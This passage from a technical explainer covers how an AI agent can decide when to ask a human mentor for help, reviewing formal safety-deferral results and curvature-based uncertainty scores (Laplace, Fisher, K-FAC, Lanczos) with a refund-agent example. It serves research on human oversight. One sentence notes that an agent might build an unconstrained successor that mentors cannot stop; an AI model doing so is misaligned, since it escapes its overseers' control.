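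The agent also hands over control at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, for periods that slowly lengthen. Without these random hand-overs, it might never discover that the mentor knows a better strategy. In the long run they take up most of the mentor's time, because the expected number of safety hand-overs stays below a fixed limit.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret, here its total shortfall against the best mentor, grows no faster than about $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ over $T$ steps, for any small positive $\epsilon$. The average shortfall per step therefore goes to zero, but the constants are enormous. Their bound on the sum of squared shortfalls includes the term $6(L+1)^2\,T^{2/3}$. That sum cannot exceed $T$, but with $L = 999$ this term alone exceeds $T$ until about $2 \times 10^{20}$ steps, which is more refunds than any shop will process.

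The safety result covers any event that a short program can recognize. If the shortest such program has $K$ bits and $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$, for a fixed constant $C$, the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit doubles both the $L$ required and the limit on the number of safety hand-overs, so preventing more complex events requires more supervision.

Compared with Cohen and Hutter's agent, Ebtekar and Cohen's has a simpler rule for deferring, has a convergence rate and supports several mentors. It can't be computed exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it treats good and bad novelty alike, so it can't be the first to achieve something its mentors never could. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

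### Deferring by distance

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use Bayesian inference because it needs a prior that contains the true world-model and a posterior that is feasible to compute. Their agent asks for help when a case is too far from the cases it has already asked about.

This works only if nearby cases call for similar handling, an assumption they call local generalization. Let $\mu(x, a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in case $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. For some constant $\lambda$ and any two cases $x$ and $x'$,

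$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le \lambda \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Reusing the mentor's answer from a similar case adds a risk of at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the two cases. The agent picks a proposed action from a weighted set of candidate policies, which it updates by asking the mentor at random times. It then finds the nearest case where it asked for help because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If that case is too far away, the agent asks again. So if the refund agent proposes to approve the gift subscription, it checks how closely the request resembles one that a colleague approved.

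Local generalization alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues divide the cases into many small sections, where learning the correct action in one doesn't help the agent choose in the others. An agent that asks about only a vanishing share of cases must guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but these risks accumulate until catastrophe is almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

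The guarantee holds again if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. As the number of cases $T$ grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe then approaches the mentor's, and the share of cases it asks about goes to zero. The bound on questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a case. For a million cases, ignoring constants, the bound is 100,000 questions with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. Language models represent text with thousands of dimensions, and with that many the bound allows a question on nearly every case.

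Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward where actions have permanent effects, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They expect an agent to ask considerably fewer questions if it starts with a dataset, as a trained model would. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves that an agent that can only abstain, with no mentor to ask, has no safe way to learn when every input is far from the familiar ones.

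### One Gaussian around one set of weights

| Result | What must contain the truth | What the agent must compute | What the mentor must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | A list of world-models and a list of mentor-models | Exact weights for both, and the worst case for every plan | Never cause the event |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | The set of all environments a program can simulate | An average that no program can compute exactly | Never cause the event |
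| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | A known, learnable class of mentor policies | Exact distances between cases | Almost always avoid catastrophe |

Replacing the posterior with the Laplace approximation's single Gaussian does not affect the assumption about the mentor, which concerns the person, or the distance rule, which never used a posterior. However, a curvature score does not automatically measure the distance that the rule requires.

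The assumptions behind the Bayesian guarantees mostly fail. Cohen and Hutter's proof requires the disastrous twin to hold a substantial share of the probability and to keep it as evidence arrives. A Gaussian gives some density to every setting of the weights, so it formally excludes nothing the network could represent, but it gives almost no probability to solutions far from its centre, however well they fit the data. The guarantee that the agent will ask fewer and fewer questions also depends on its learning from each answer. If the shop deploys a network with fixed weights and never updates the posterior, the agent will keep asking about the same kind of subscription.

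Another mismatch is that a world-model predicts the consequences of an action, while the refund agent's network predicts a decision or some text. Even an exact posterior over the network's weights would mainly represent uncertainty about what to output, so it would be closer to the imitation agent's posterior than to the pessimistic agent's.

A network with a single weight $w$ shows how a local Gaussian can miss a rival explanation. Suppose it predicts the payoff of approving a refund as

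$$w^2 + wx$$

where $x$ is 0 for an ordinary order and 1 for a gift subscription. The training data are 100 ordinary orders with an average payoff of 1 and a noise variance of 1. Both $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ fit them equally well. For the gift subscription, however, $w = 1$ predicts a payoff of 2 and $w = -1$ predicts 0.

Suppose training stops at $w = 1$. The curvature there is 400, so the Gaussian has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, and the other solution is 40 standard deviations away. Under the Gaussian, the predicted payoff for the subscription is 2, give or take 0.15. If the prior treats both signs alike, the full posterior puts half its weight on payoffs near 2 and half on payoffs near 0, which gives a standard deviation of about 1. If refusing has a certain payoff of 1, an agent that plans for the worst of both solutions won't approve the refund, but one that uses the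 Gaussian will confidently approve it. Another 300 ordinary orders would make this worse, because they would halve the Gaussian's spread without ruling out $w = -1$.

Adding a second weight $v$ that contributes $vx$ to the prediction makes the local Gaussian work. Ordinary orders have $x = 0$, so the data don't constrain $v$, and the loss is flat in that direction. With a prior precision of 1, the Gaussian's standard deviation for the subscription rises to about 1, and a deferral rule could respond to it. The local Gaussian captures uncertainty that appears as a flat direction around the trained weights, but misses a separate valley with a different answer. A deep ensemble, several models trained separately, might find both valleys.

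## Computing an uncertainty score from curvature

An ordinary training loss is, up to a constant, a negative log probability, so its curvature defines a Gaussian over the network's weights. This Gaussian gives a variance for any network output, and a further calculation turns that variance into an uncertainty score that an agent can compare with a threshold.

### From the loss to the variance of an output

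Training a classifier usually means minimizing cross-entropy, which adds up the negative log-probabilities that the network gives to the correct labels. Squared error, the usual loss for predicting numbers, has the same interpretation if the noise is Gaussian, as Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) explain in their tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*. Most training also penalizes large weights. With $x_n$ and $y_n$ as the $n$-th training case and its label, the total loss is

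$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid x_n, w) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the probability of the labels times the prior, which is the distribution over the weights before seeing any data. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $1/\alpha$ for every weight, where $\alpha$ is called the prior precision. Its negative logarithm is then the penalty term, also known as weight decay, plus a constant. So $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-posterior plus a constant, and the weights $\hat w$ that minimize it are the most probable ones.

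At the minimum the slope is zero, so the first term that matters in an expansion of the loss around $\hat w$ is the quadratic one:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) \approx \mathcal{L}(\hat w) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - \hat w)^\top (A + \alpha I)(w - \hat w)$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the data term, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Taking the exponential of $-\mathcal{L}$ turns this quadratic into a Gaussian centred on $\hat w$ with covariance

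$$\Sigma = (A + \alpha I)^{-1}$$

This is the Laplace approximation. A direction with no curvature keeps the prior's variance of $1/\alpha$.

The next step goes from weights to outputs. Let $f(x, w)$ be one output of the network, and let $J$ be its gradient with respect to the weights at $\hat w$, written as a row. A small change $\delta$ in the weights changes the output by about $J\delta$. If $\delta$ has covariance $\Sigma$, the output has variance

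$$v = J\,\Sigma\,J^\top = \sum_i \frac{(J u_i)^2}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

The sum on the right runs over the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $A$, which are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along $u_i$. A case has a large variance when its output is sensitive to weight changes along directions that the training data constrained only weakly. In a classifier, $f$ is normally a logit, one of the raw scores that the softmax converts into probabilities. With several logits, $J$ has one row for each and $v$ becomes a small matrix.

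### A model with two weights

Suppose the shop's training data contain 100 decided toaster returns, and the shop has since added four decided gift subscriptions. A logistic model represents a toaster return as $(1, 0)$ and a subscription as $(0, 1)$. Its logit is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its probability of "approve" is $1/(1 + e^{-\text{logit}})$. Assume both weights are 2.2. The model gives "approve" a probability of 0.90 for either request, so the probability alone doesn't reflect that the data contain 25 times as many toaster returns as subscriptions.

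The curvature can. Each training case adds $0.90 \times 0.10$, or about 0.09, to the curvature of its own weight, which makes 8.98 for the toaster weight and 0.36 for the subscription weight. With a prior precision of 1, the two logit variances are

$$\frac{1}{8.98 + 1} \approx 0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{0.36 + 1} \approx 0.74$$

If the prior precision is reduced to 0.1 and the weights are held fixed, the toaster variance rises only slightly, to 0.11, while the subscription variance triples to about 2.2. With no subscription cases, the subscription variance would be $1/\alpha$, which is 1 under the first prior and 10 under the second. Much of the score's scale on unfamiliar cases therefore comes from the choice of prior precision.

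The prior precision can also change how the cases rank by uncertainty. An order for three toasters, represented as $(3, 0)$, has a gradient three times as long as that of a single toaster, so its logit variance is nine times as large. At a prior precision of 1, this variance is 0.90, above the subscription's 0.74. At 0.1, it is 0.99, well below the subscription's 2.2. Moving the deferral threshold can't undo this change in ranking.

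Setting both weights to 2.2 keeps the arithmetic simple, but training would not produce these weights. With a prior precision of 1, even four approvals out of four would leave the subscription weight at about 1.04 and its probability at 0.74, because the prior pulls a weight with little data towards zero. The probability would then already reflect some of the uncertainty that comes from having little data.

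### Hessian, Gauss-Newton, Fisher and empirical Fisher

The derivation uses the Hessian, the exact matrix of second derivatives. Neural network training often stops at a point where the loss curves downwards in some directions. If the curvature in a direction is below $-\alpha$, the formula gives a negative variance.

Researchers therefore usually replace the Hessian with the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix. The loss on each case depends on the weights in two stages, since the weights determine the outputs and the outputs determine the loss. By the chain rule, the Hessian has two parts:

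$$A = \sum_n J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n + \sum_{n,m} r_{nm}\,\nabla^2 f_{nm}$$

In the first sum, $J_n$ is the gradient of the outputs on case $n$, and $\Lambda_n$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. In the second sum, $r_{nm}$ is the slope of the loss with respect to output $m$, and $\nabla^2 f_{nm}$ contains that output's second derivatives. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first sum, which can't give negative curvature under cross-entropy or squared error. It equals the Hessian if the outputs are linear in the weights, as in the two-weight model, or if the model fits the data perfectly, which makes every $r_{nm}$ zero.

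When those conditions don't hold, the two matrices can differ greatly. Dangel and colleagues derive both for the Rosenbrock function, a standard test case for optimizers. One version of the function is $(1 - x_1)^2 + 10(x_2 - x_1^2)^2$. At the point $(0, 1)$, the Hessian's entry for $x_1$ is −38 and the Gauss-Newton entry is 2, so the Gauss-Newton matrix misses the function's downward curvature along $x_1$ at that point.

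The Fisher matrix comes from a different idea, namely how fast the model's predicted distribution changes as the weights move. Write $g_n(y)$ for the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x_n, w)$ at the trained weights. The Fisher matrix is

$$F = \sum_n \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x_n, \hat w)}\big[g_n(y)\,g_n(y)^\top\big]$$

The labels $y$ in this average come from the model's own predictions. The Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are identical for softmax classifiers with cross-entropy and for squared error with a fixed noise level, so people use the two names interchangeably.

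The empirical Fisher replaces the average with the label actually found in the training data:

$$\tilde F = \sum_n g_n(y_n)\,g_n(y_n)^\top$$

The empirical Fisher is easy to compute because training already produces the gradients it uses. But *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that it need not capture curvature at all. Despite its name, it isn't a sample-based estimate of the Fisher matrix, because it uses the labels in the training data instead of labels sampled from the model's predictions. The two matrices become close only if the model's probabilities match the true ones and there is plenty of data.

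For the four gift subscriptions, the true Fisher matrix gives a logit variance of 0.74 whatever the labels were, provided the weights stay the same. In the empirical version, a case labelled "approve" contributes $(1 - 0.90)^2 = 0.01$, and a case labelled "refuse" contributes $0.90^2 = 0.81$. The variance is therefore 0.96 if all four were approved, but falls to 0.54 if one was refused. The surprising refusal makes the agent look more certain when it ought to make the agent more careful. For the 100 toasters, the two matrices would be equal if there were 90 approvals and 10 refusals, because the share of approvals would then match the model's 0.90.

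When a network memorizes its training labels, its gradients on the training cases shrink towards zero, and so does the empirical Fisher, even in directions that the data constrain tightly. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) calls the empirical version "considerably less useful" as a curvature matrix.

Anyone who builds a trigger on existing software should check which matrix it computes. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues also report that third parties reimplemented K-FAC, a compressed form of the Fisher matrix for large networks, using the empirical Fisher instead. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library that offers both matrices under separate names.

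### Sampling the weights or linearizing the network

The direct way to get predictions from the Gaussian is to draw several sets of weights, run the full network with each and average the results. The alternative is to linearize the network, which means replacing it near $\hat w$ with its tangent, $f(x, \hat w) + J(w - \hat w)$. The variance formula above is exact for the tangent model, so there is no need to draw or store extra sets of weights.

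Linearizing the network gives far better results than sampling alone, even though it adds a second approximation. In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 44,000 weights on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With the same Gaussian, the linearized predictions were right on 92.6% of test images and the sampled ones on 14.6%, where guessing would get about 10%. When the task was to tell digits from pictures of clothing, the linearized version had an AUROC of 0.76 and the sampled version 0.50, which is no better than chance. An agent using the sampled version could not have relied on its uncertainty score to recognize unfamiliar images and defer, and if it acted on the averaged predictions, it would also have misclassified most digits.

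Roy and colleagues trace the failure to directions in which the weights change but the network's predictions on the training data don't. Their simplest example is a network with two weights,

$$f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ give the same function, as does any positive pair whose product is 1. These pairs form a curve. At $(1, 1)$ the curve runs in the direction $(-1, 1)$, so the loss has no curvature in that direction and the Gaussian gives it the full prior variance.

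But the Gaussian spreads along a straight line, and the curve bends away from it. One step of $(-1, 1)$ leads to the weights $(0, 2)$, where the network outputs zero for every input, so a network sampled there has lost everything it learned. The same step doesn't change the linearized model's output. For positive $x$, the gradient is $J = (x, x)$, and its dot product with $(-1, 1)$ is zero.

Modern networks usually have far more weights than training cases, so they have a huge number of flat directions, and almost any random draw moves far along many of them. Adding training data while keeping the number of weights fixed leaves fewer flat directions, and when Roy and colleagues did this, the sampled predictions improved, as expected. Raising the prior precision also helps by keeping the samples close to $\hat w$, but it shrinks the predictive uncertainty to almost nothing.

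Moving the weights along some flat directions changes the decision on a gift subscription but not on any toaster, so these directions are not redundant. Near $\hat w$, such a direction adds to the linearized variance of the prediction for the subscription only. A direction that changes no prediction adds no variance.

Even so, the linearized score depends on which of several equivalent sets of weights training reached. The earlier ReLU network is an example, with one training case at $x = 1$, squared-error loss, a noise variance of 1 and a prior precision of 1. The variance of the output at $x = 1$ is 0.67 at the weights $(1, 1)$ and 0.99 at $(0.1, 10)$, although both pairs give the same function. Weight decay favours the balanced pair, but training that stops early may not reach it.

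Roy and colleagues' own remedy is to reach each sample through many small steps, recomputing the curvature after each one so that the path can bend. The linearized method corresponds to taking a single step. On MNIST, the many-step method raised accuracy to 98.7% and the AUROC for detecting images of clothing to 0.91. But it multiplies the running time, and the simplified curvature matrices that large networks require do not preserve the property it relies on. For an agent that needs a score at many steps of a task, the linearized variance is more practical.

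### From a variance to a decision score

Logit variance alone doesn't measure doubt about a decision. With a prior precision of 1, the order of three toasters had the highest logit variance in the example, 0.90. But its logit is 6.6, which gives an approval probability of 0.999, and lowering the logit by two standard deviations would still leave that probability at 0.99. Three conversions take the logit's value into account.

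- The standard deviation of the class probability is roughly $p(1-p)\sqrt{v}$ when $v$ is small. For larger $v$, averaging over the Gaussian gives an accurate figure.
- The mutual information from the first section, with the averages taken over the Gaussian, is the epistemic score that Duffield and colleagues use.
- The adjusted probability averages the class probability over the Gaussian. A common approximation for two classes divides the logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$ before converting it to a probability.

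With more than two classes, the software can draw logits from their small joint Gaussian and apply the softmax to each draw. This takes very little compute because it requires no further runs of the network.

| Case | Prior precision | Logit variance | Standard deviation of the probability | Mutual information (bits) | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.90 |
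| Toaster | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.90 |
| Subscription | 1 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Subscription | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.83 |

The mutual information separates the two requests most sharply, by a factor of about 8 under the first prior and 20 under the second. It is the natural choice for ranking cases by how much uncertainty more data would resolve. The adjusted probability mixes ignorance with noise and differs by only a few percentage points between the two requests. However, it can be used directly in the cost rule, where an error costs the shop 200 dollars and a review costs 5.

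Suppose a colleague would get 10% of these subscriptions wrong. With a prior precision of 1, the agent's estimated error rate is about 2.5 percentage points higher than the colleague's, and deferring roughly breaks even. With a prior precision of 0.1, the gap is 6.6 points, and deferring saves about $8 per case. Both calculations use the same training data and weights, so only the prior precision changes whether the agent should defer.

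### Choosing the prior precision

The simplest choice for the prior precision is the weight decay used in training, since the derivation treats the two as the same constant. Nodet and George (2026) found in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* that a value close to it worked well on two small image datasets. Most software averages the loss over the training cases, but the derivation sums it, so the prior precision is the weight-decay coefficient times the number of cases. For the shop's 104 cases, a coefficient of 0.01 means a prior precision of 1.04. Dangel and colleagues warn that mixing up sums and averages commonly causes scaling bugs in this kind of code.

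Engineers tune weight decay for accuracy, though, and nothing guarantees that the same value gives sensible uncertainty. A more principled method picks the $\alpha$ that makes the training labels most probable after averaging over all weights. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, credits MacKay with bringing this method from linear models to neural networks in 1992. Under the Laplace approximation, the best value satisfies

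$$\alpha\,\lVert \hat w \rVert^2 = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

The right side roughly counts the directions that the data determine. A direction adds nearly 1 if its curvature is far above $\alpha$ and nearly 0 if it is far below. In the two-weight model, with both weights held at 2.2, the solution is $\alpha \approx 0.17$, and the subscription's logit variance is about 1.9.

The formula assumes that training reached the minimum of the loss and that the size of the weights affects the network's predictions. Antorán Cabiscol found that modern practice violates both assumptions. Stochastic optimization and early stopping leave the network short of the minimum. Normalization layers rescale signals to a standard size, so doubling the weights that feed such a layer changes $\lVert \hat w \rVert^2$ without changing any prediction. He developed a version of the method that works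 under these conditions and applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights.

Another option is to choose the $\alpha$ whose adjusted probabilities have the lowest negative log-likelihood on cases kept out of training. This method is simple and makes few assumptions, but if nearly all the held-out cases are toasters, almost any $\alpha$ fits them equally well, because the toaster variance hardly depends on $\alpha$. For deferral, the held-out set therefore needs some unfamiliar requests, such as a whole category that the shop left out of training on purpose.

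Nodet and George estimate how much a prediction would have varied if the training labels had come out differently, again using the linearized network. Their basic formula resembles the Laplace variance, but its constant $\alpha$ only stabilizes the calculation and isn't interpreted as a prior. The two variances nearly agree where the data constrain the weights well. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, however, the Laplace variance is $1/(\lambda + \alpha)$ and theirs is proportional to $\lambda/(\lambda + \alpha)^2$. Theirs falls to zero when there are no data, because different labels can't change a weight that no training case involves. For the two-weight model with a constant of 1, their formula would give the four subscriptions a variance of 0.19, and zero if the shop had never seen one.

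This is a serious flaw in principle for a deferral trigger, because the agent would look most certain about the requests it knows least about. The problem is less severe in real networks because a new kind of input shares many features with old ones. When Nodet and George removed a class of images from the training data, their basic score detected test images of that class with an AUROC of 0.80 on MNIST and 0.69 on a similar set of clothing pictures. The score also distinguished mistakes from correct predictions fairly well on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75 for two types of network.

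A second version of their estimator weights each training case by the square of the model's error on it. The resulting matrix is close to the empirical Fisher, but it multiplies the variance where a misused empirical Fisher would divide it, so surprising labels raise the uncertainty, as they should. Nodet and George randomized the labels of one group of images and divided this second variance by the first. The ratio identified test images from that group almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST and 0.99 on the clothing pictures. A shop could use the same ratio to tell whether its agent's uncertainty about subscriptions comes from too few examples or from inconsistent staff decisions.

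## Approximating curvature in large networks

The curvature matrix of the two-weight model had four entries. The matrix for a language model with 8 billion weights would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, enough to fill 256 million one-terabyte drives at four bytes per entry. The variance formula also needs the inverse of this matrix. Any method for a large network therefore has to replace the matrix with a smaller approximation, and the approximation affects which requests look uncertain.

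A single layer with 4096 inputs and 4096 outputs, or about 17 million weights, shows how much the common approximations save.

| Stored for the layer | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exact block of the curvature matrix | $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 1.1 petabytes |
| Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC | 50 million | 201 megabytes |
| K-FAC | 34 million | 134 megabytes |
| Diagonal | 17 million | 67 megabytes |

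### Diagonal and K-FAC

The diagonal approximation keeps only each weight's curvature and ignores all interactions between weights, so inverting it takes just one division per weight.

Suppose all 100 subscription requests in the shop's data were gifts, so the features "gift" and "subscription" always occurred together. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but not either weight separately. If each request adds 1 to the curvature along the sum and the prior precision is 1, the exact logit variance for a subscription that isn't a gift is 0.50. The diagonal version gives 0.01 because each weight looks well tested on its own, so it would miss a request that should go to a colleague.

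K-FAC keeps many of these interactions. For one case, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors: the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradient $g$ of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's outputs. The exact Fisher block averages the combined products over the training cases, while K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big]$$

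The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so the software only has to invert two 4096 × 4096 matrices. To include the prior precision, which is a constant, it can add it to each product of an eigenvalue of one matrix and an eigenvalue of the other.

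K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, as well as any link between a layer's inputs and its output gradients. Because of the second omission, K-FAC can miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts. Suppose the shop has decided 80 toaster refunds and 20 subscription exchanges, but nobody has asked for a subscription refund. Each case adds 1 to the curvature of the weight that connects its product to its type of decision.

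| Combination | Cases seen | Exact variance | K-FAC variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster, refund | 80 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Toaster, exchange | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Subscription, refund | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Subscription, exchange | 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

K-FAC multiplies the share of subscriptions by the share of refunds, so it estimates 16 subscription refunds when there were none. This makes the unseen request look safer than the exchange the shop has handled 20 times.

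The eigenvalue-corrected form, which Dangel and colleagues credit to George and others in 2018, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the actual mean squared gradient along each one. In this example, the correction restores the exact variances. In a real network, the correction removes only part of the error because the eigenvectors are also approximate. The corrected form stores one more number per weight and needs a second pass through the data.

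### What a query costs

With K-FAC, the variance of an output is a sum over layers:

$$v = \sum_\ell \big(a_\ell^\top Q_\ell^{-1} a_\ell\big)\big(g_\ell^\top H_\ell^{-1} g_\ell\big)$$

$Q_\ell$ and $H_\ell$ are the layer's two stored matrices, and $g_\ell$ is now the gradient of the output in question. The first factor is large when the layer's inputs are unlike those seen in training, and the second is large when the output depends on the layer in an unusual way. Computing $g_\ell$ takes one backward pass per output.

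The formula needs one backward pass per output, which is fast for a refund agent with a single approve-or-refuse logit but slow for a model with hundreds of outputs. In *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for self-driving cars that describes each object with nine numbers. It found about 97 objects per scene, so the formula required some 880 backward passes and took 10.6 seconds. Their faster version draws ten random weight changes from the K-FAC Gaussian, moves the weights a tiny fraction of the way along each, and records how far the outputs shift. The spread of these shifts gives an estimate of the variance of every output at once, in 0.54 seconds.

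By one measure of accuracy, the fast version flagged 40% of the inaccurate objects as uncertain, while the formula it approximates flagged 14%. This gap is a reason for caution, because a faithful approximation should give roughly the same result as the original. The fast version's share fell to 1% when the researchers made the steps 10,000 times larger, which suggests that rounding error in the very small steps may explain part of the gain. The researchers also computed the curvature from training-loss gradients, which makes it an empirical Fisher matrix with the weaknesses described earlier.

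K-FAC took more memory than the arithmetic for square layers suggests. The detector takes up 35 megabytes, but the K-FAC matrices for the whole network take up 651 megabytes. Convolutional layers are a likely reason. A convolutional layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has about 590,000 weights, but its two K-FAC matrices hold 5.4 million numbers, or about nine per weight.

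### Using only part of the network

A last-layer method treats everything before the final layer as fixed. If 4096 features feed into one approval logit, the exact curvature matrix for that layer has only 17 million entries. The gradient of the logit is the list of features, which the network has already computed, so the method needs no backward pass. But it ignores uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers turn a gift subscription and an ordinary order into nearly the same features, both requests get nearly the same uncertainty score.

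On the driving detector, K-FAC for the output layers alone took 173 megabytes. Extending it to the whole network raised the share of objects that were accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain from 62% to 72%, but the share of inaccurate objects flagged as uncertain fell from 40% to 33%. The second measure matters more for deferral because it is the share of mistakes that the system would pass to a person.

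Another option is to choose a subset of weights from anywhere in the network and hold the rest fixed. In language models fine-tuned with LoRA, the adapter weights are a ready-made subset. In other networks, the engineer has to decide which weights to include.

Fifen, Karambal and Hennig (2026), in *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra*, compared ways of choosing which weights to include on a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The classifier had only 11,878 weights, so they could also compute the exact Laplace posterior, which reduced the negative log-likelihood from 0.2613 to 0.2498. Using only the 1,000 largest weights reduced it to 0.2584, a quarter of the improvement. Choosing weights using a diagonal approximation failed completely, because it picked weights that hardly affected the predictions and left some outputs with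 zero variance.

### Low rank and the directions left over

In trained networks, a few directions usually have far higher curvature than the others. Lanczos iteration finds these directions without building the full curvature matrix. It starts from a random direction, multiplies it by the curvature matrix, removes the overlap with the directions it already has, and repeats. Automatic differentiation can compute each product from the network and the training data, much as in ordinary training. After $k$ steps, the method uses a small $k \times k$ matrix to estimate the strongest curvatures and their directions.

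Each direction contains one number per weight, so storing 100 directions for an 8-billion-weight model takes 3.2 terabytes. Lanczos also finds the directions the data constrain most, but the variance is largest in the directions they constrain least. The method therefore needs a rule for estimating the variance in the directions it didn't find.

In a hypothetical example, four directions have curvatures of 99, 9, 0 and 0, the prior precision is 1, and a Lanczos run finds only the first direction.

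| Curvature | Exact variance | Zero for the rest | Prior variance for the rest | Average variance for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

Setting the rest to zero discards almost all the uncertainty, including all of it in the two directions the data don't constrain. Using the prior variance is safer but makes the second direction look ten times as uncertain as it is.

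Fifen and colleagues keep the block that Lanczos explored and add a correction for its link to the unexplored directions. This correction takes little computation because a matrix in Lanczos form connects the two parts through a single number, the residual of the last step. They estimate the total remaining variance with short Lanczos runs that start from random vectors and project out the explored directions at every step. They then spread nearly all of that variance evenly over the remaining directions, so each gets roughly the average. The result preserves the total variance of the exact posterior, but it can't be used to distinguish a remaining direction that the training data constrain fairly well from one they don't constrain at all.

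### Good calibration with the wrong posterior

Fifen and colleagues measured how far each approximation was from the exact Laplace posterior on Fashion-MNIST. For every test image, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximate and exact Gaussians over the logits, which is zero if the two are identical. They also measured calibration error.

| Method | Divergence from the exact posterior | Calibration error |
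|---|---|---|
| Exact Laplace | 0 | 0.0154 |
| Lanczos with averaged remainder, 1,000 steps | 0.016 | 0.0168 |
| K-FAC | 0.98 | 0.0260 |
| Diagonal | 5.25 | 0.0152 |
| Trained weights only | n/a | 0.0275 |

The diagonal version was about as well calibrated as the exact posterior and slightly better calibrated than the new method at 1,000 steps. The new method reached 0.0151 at 670 steps, so the two effectively tied for the best result. But the diagonal version's divergence was more than 300 times as large.

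An approximate posterior can be well calibrated and still be poor, because calibration error averages over many predictions. The approximation can give too much variance to some images and too little to others and still match the overall error rate. A shop that checked only calibration could approve the diagonal score, then find that it sends routine toaster returns to a colleague and lets unusual subscriptions through.

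A small divergence from the exact Laplace posterior doesn't prove that a score is useful for deferral, because that posterior may miss a rival solution. Divergence can also increase without affecting the ranking by variance, as it would if every variance were doubled. Fifen and colleagues did not test whether any of the scores ranked wrong predictions above right ones.

Their larger test, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 672,890 weights, gave some support to the simpler rule, which fills the leftover directions with the prior variance. This rule came closer to the exact posterior at 20, 50 and 100 directions, while the averaging method was ahead at 200 and reached a divergence below 0.0001 at 500. The simpler rule did well partly because the researchers built the curvature matrix from only 200 training images with ten outputs each. At most 2,000 directions could therefore have any curvature,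 and the prior variance was correct for nearly all the leftover directions.

### The kernel posterior

Some of the researchers who worked with Roy on the problem of flat directions also developed a posterior that ignores differences in curvature. Multiplying the Laplace variance in direction $i$ by the prior precision gives

$$\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

which is 1 where there is no curvature and close to 0 where the curvature is far above $\alpha$. The kernel posterior uses only these two extremes. It assigns a variance of one to directions that leave every training output unchanged and zero to all others. The name comes from linear algebra, where the kernel of a matrix is the set of directions it maps to zero. For a linearized network, this is the exact posterior if the training labels contain no noise and the network fits them perfectly.

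Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions in which some training output changes. The uncertainty score for a new case with output gradient $J$ is then

$$s(x) = \lVert J \rVert^2 - \lVert J U \rVert^2$$

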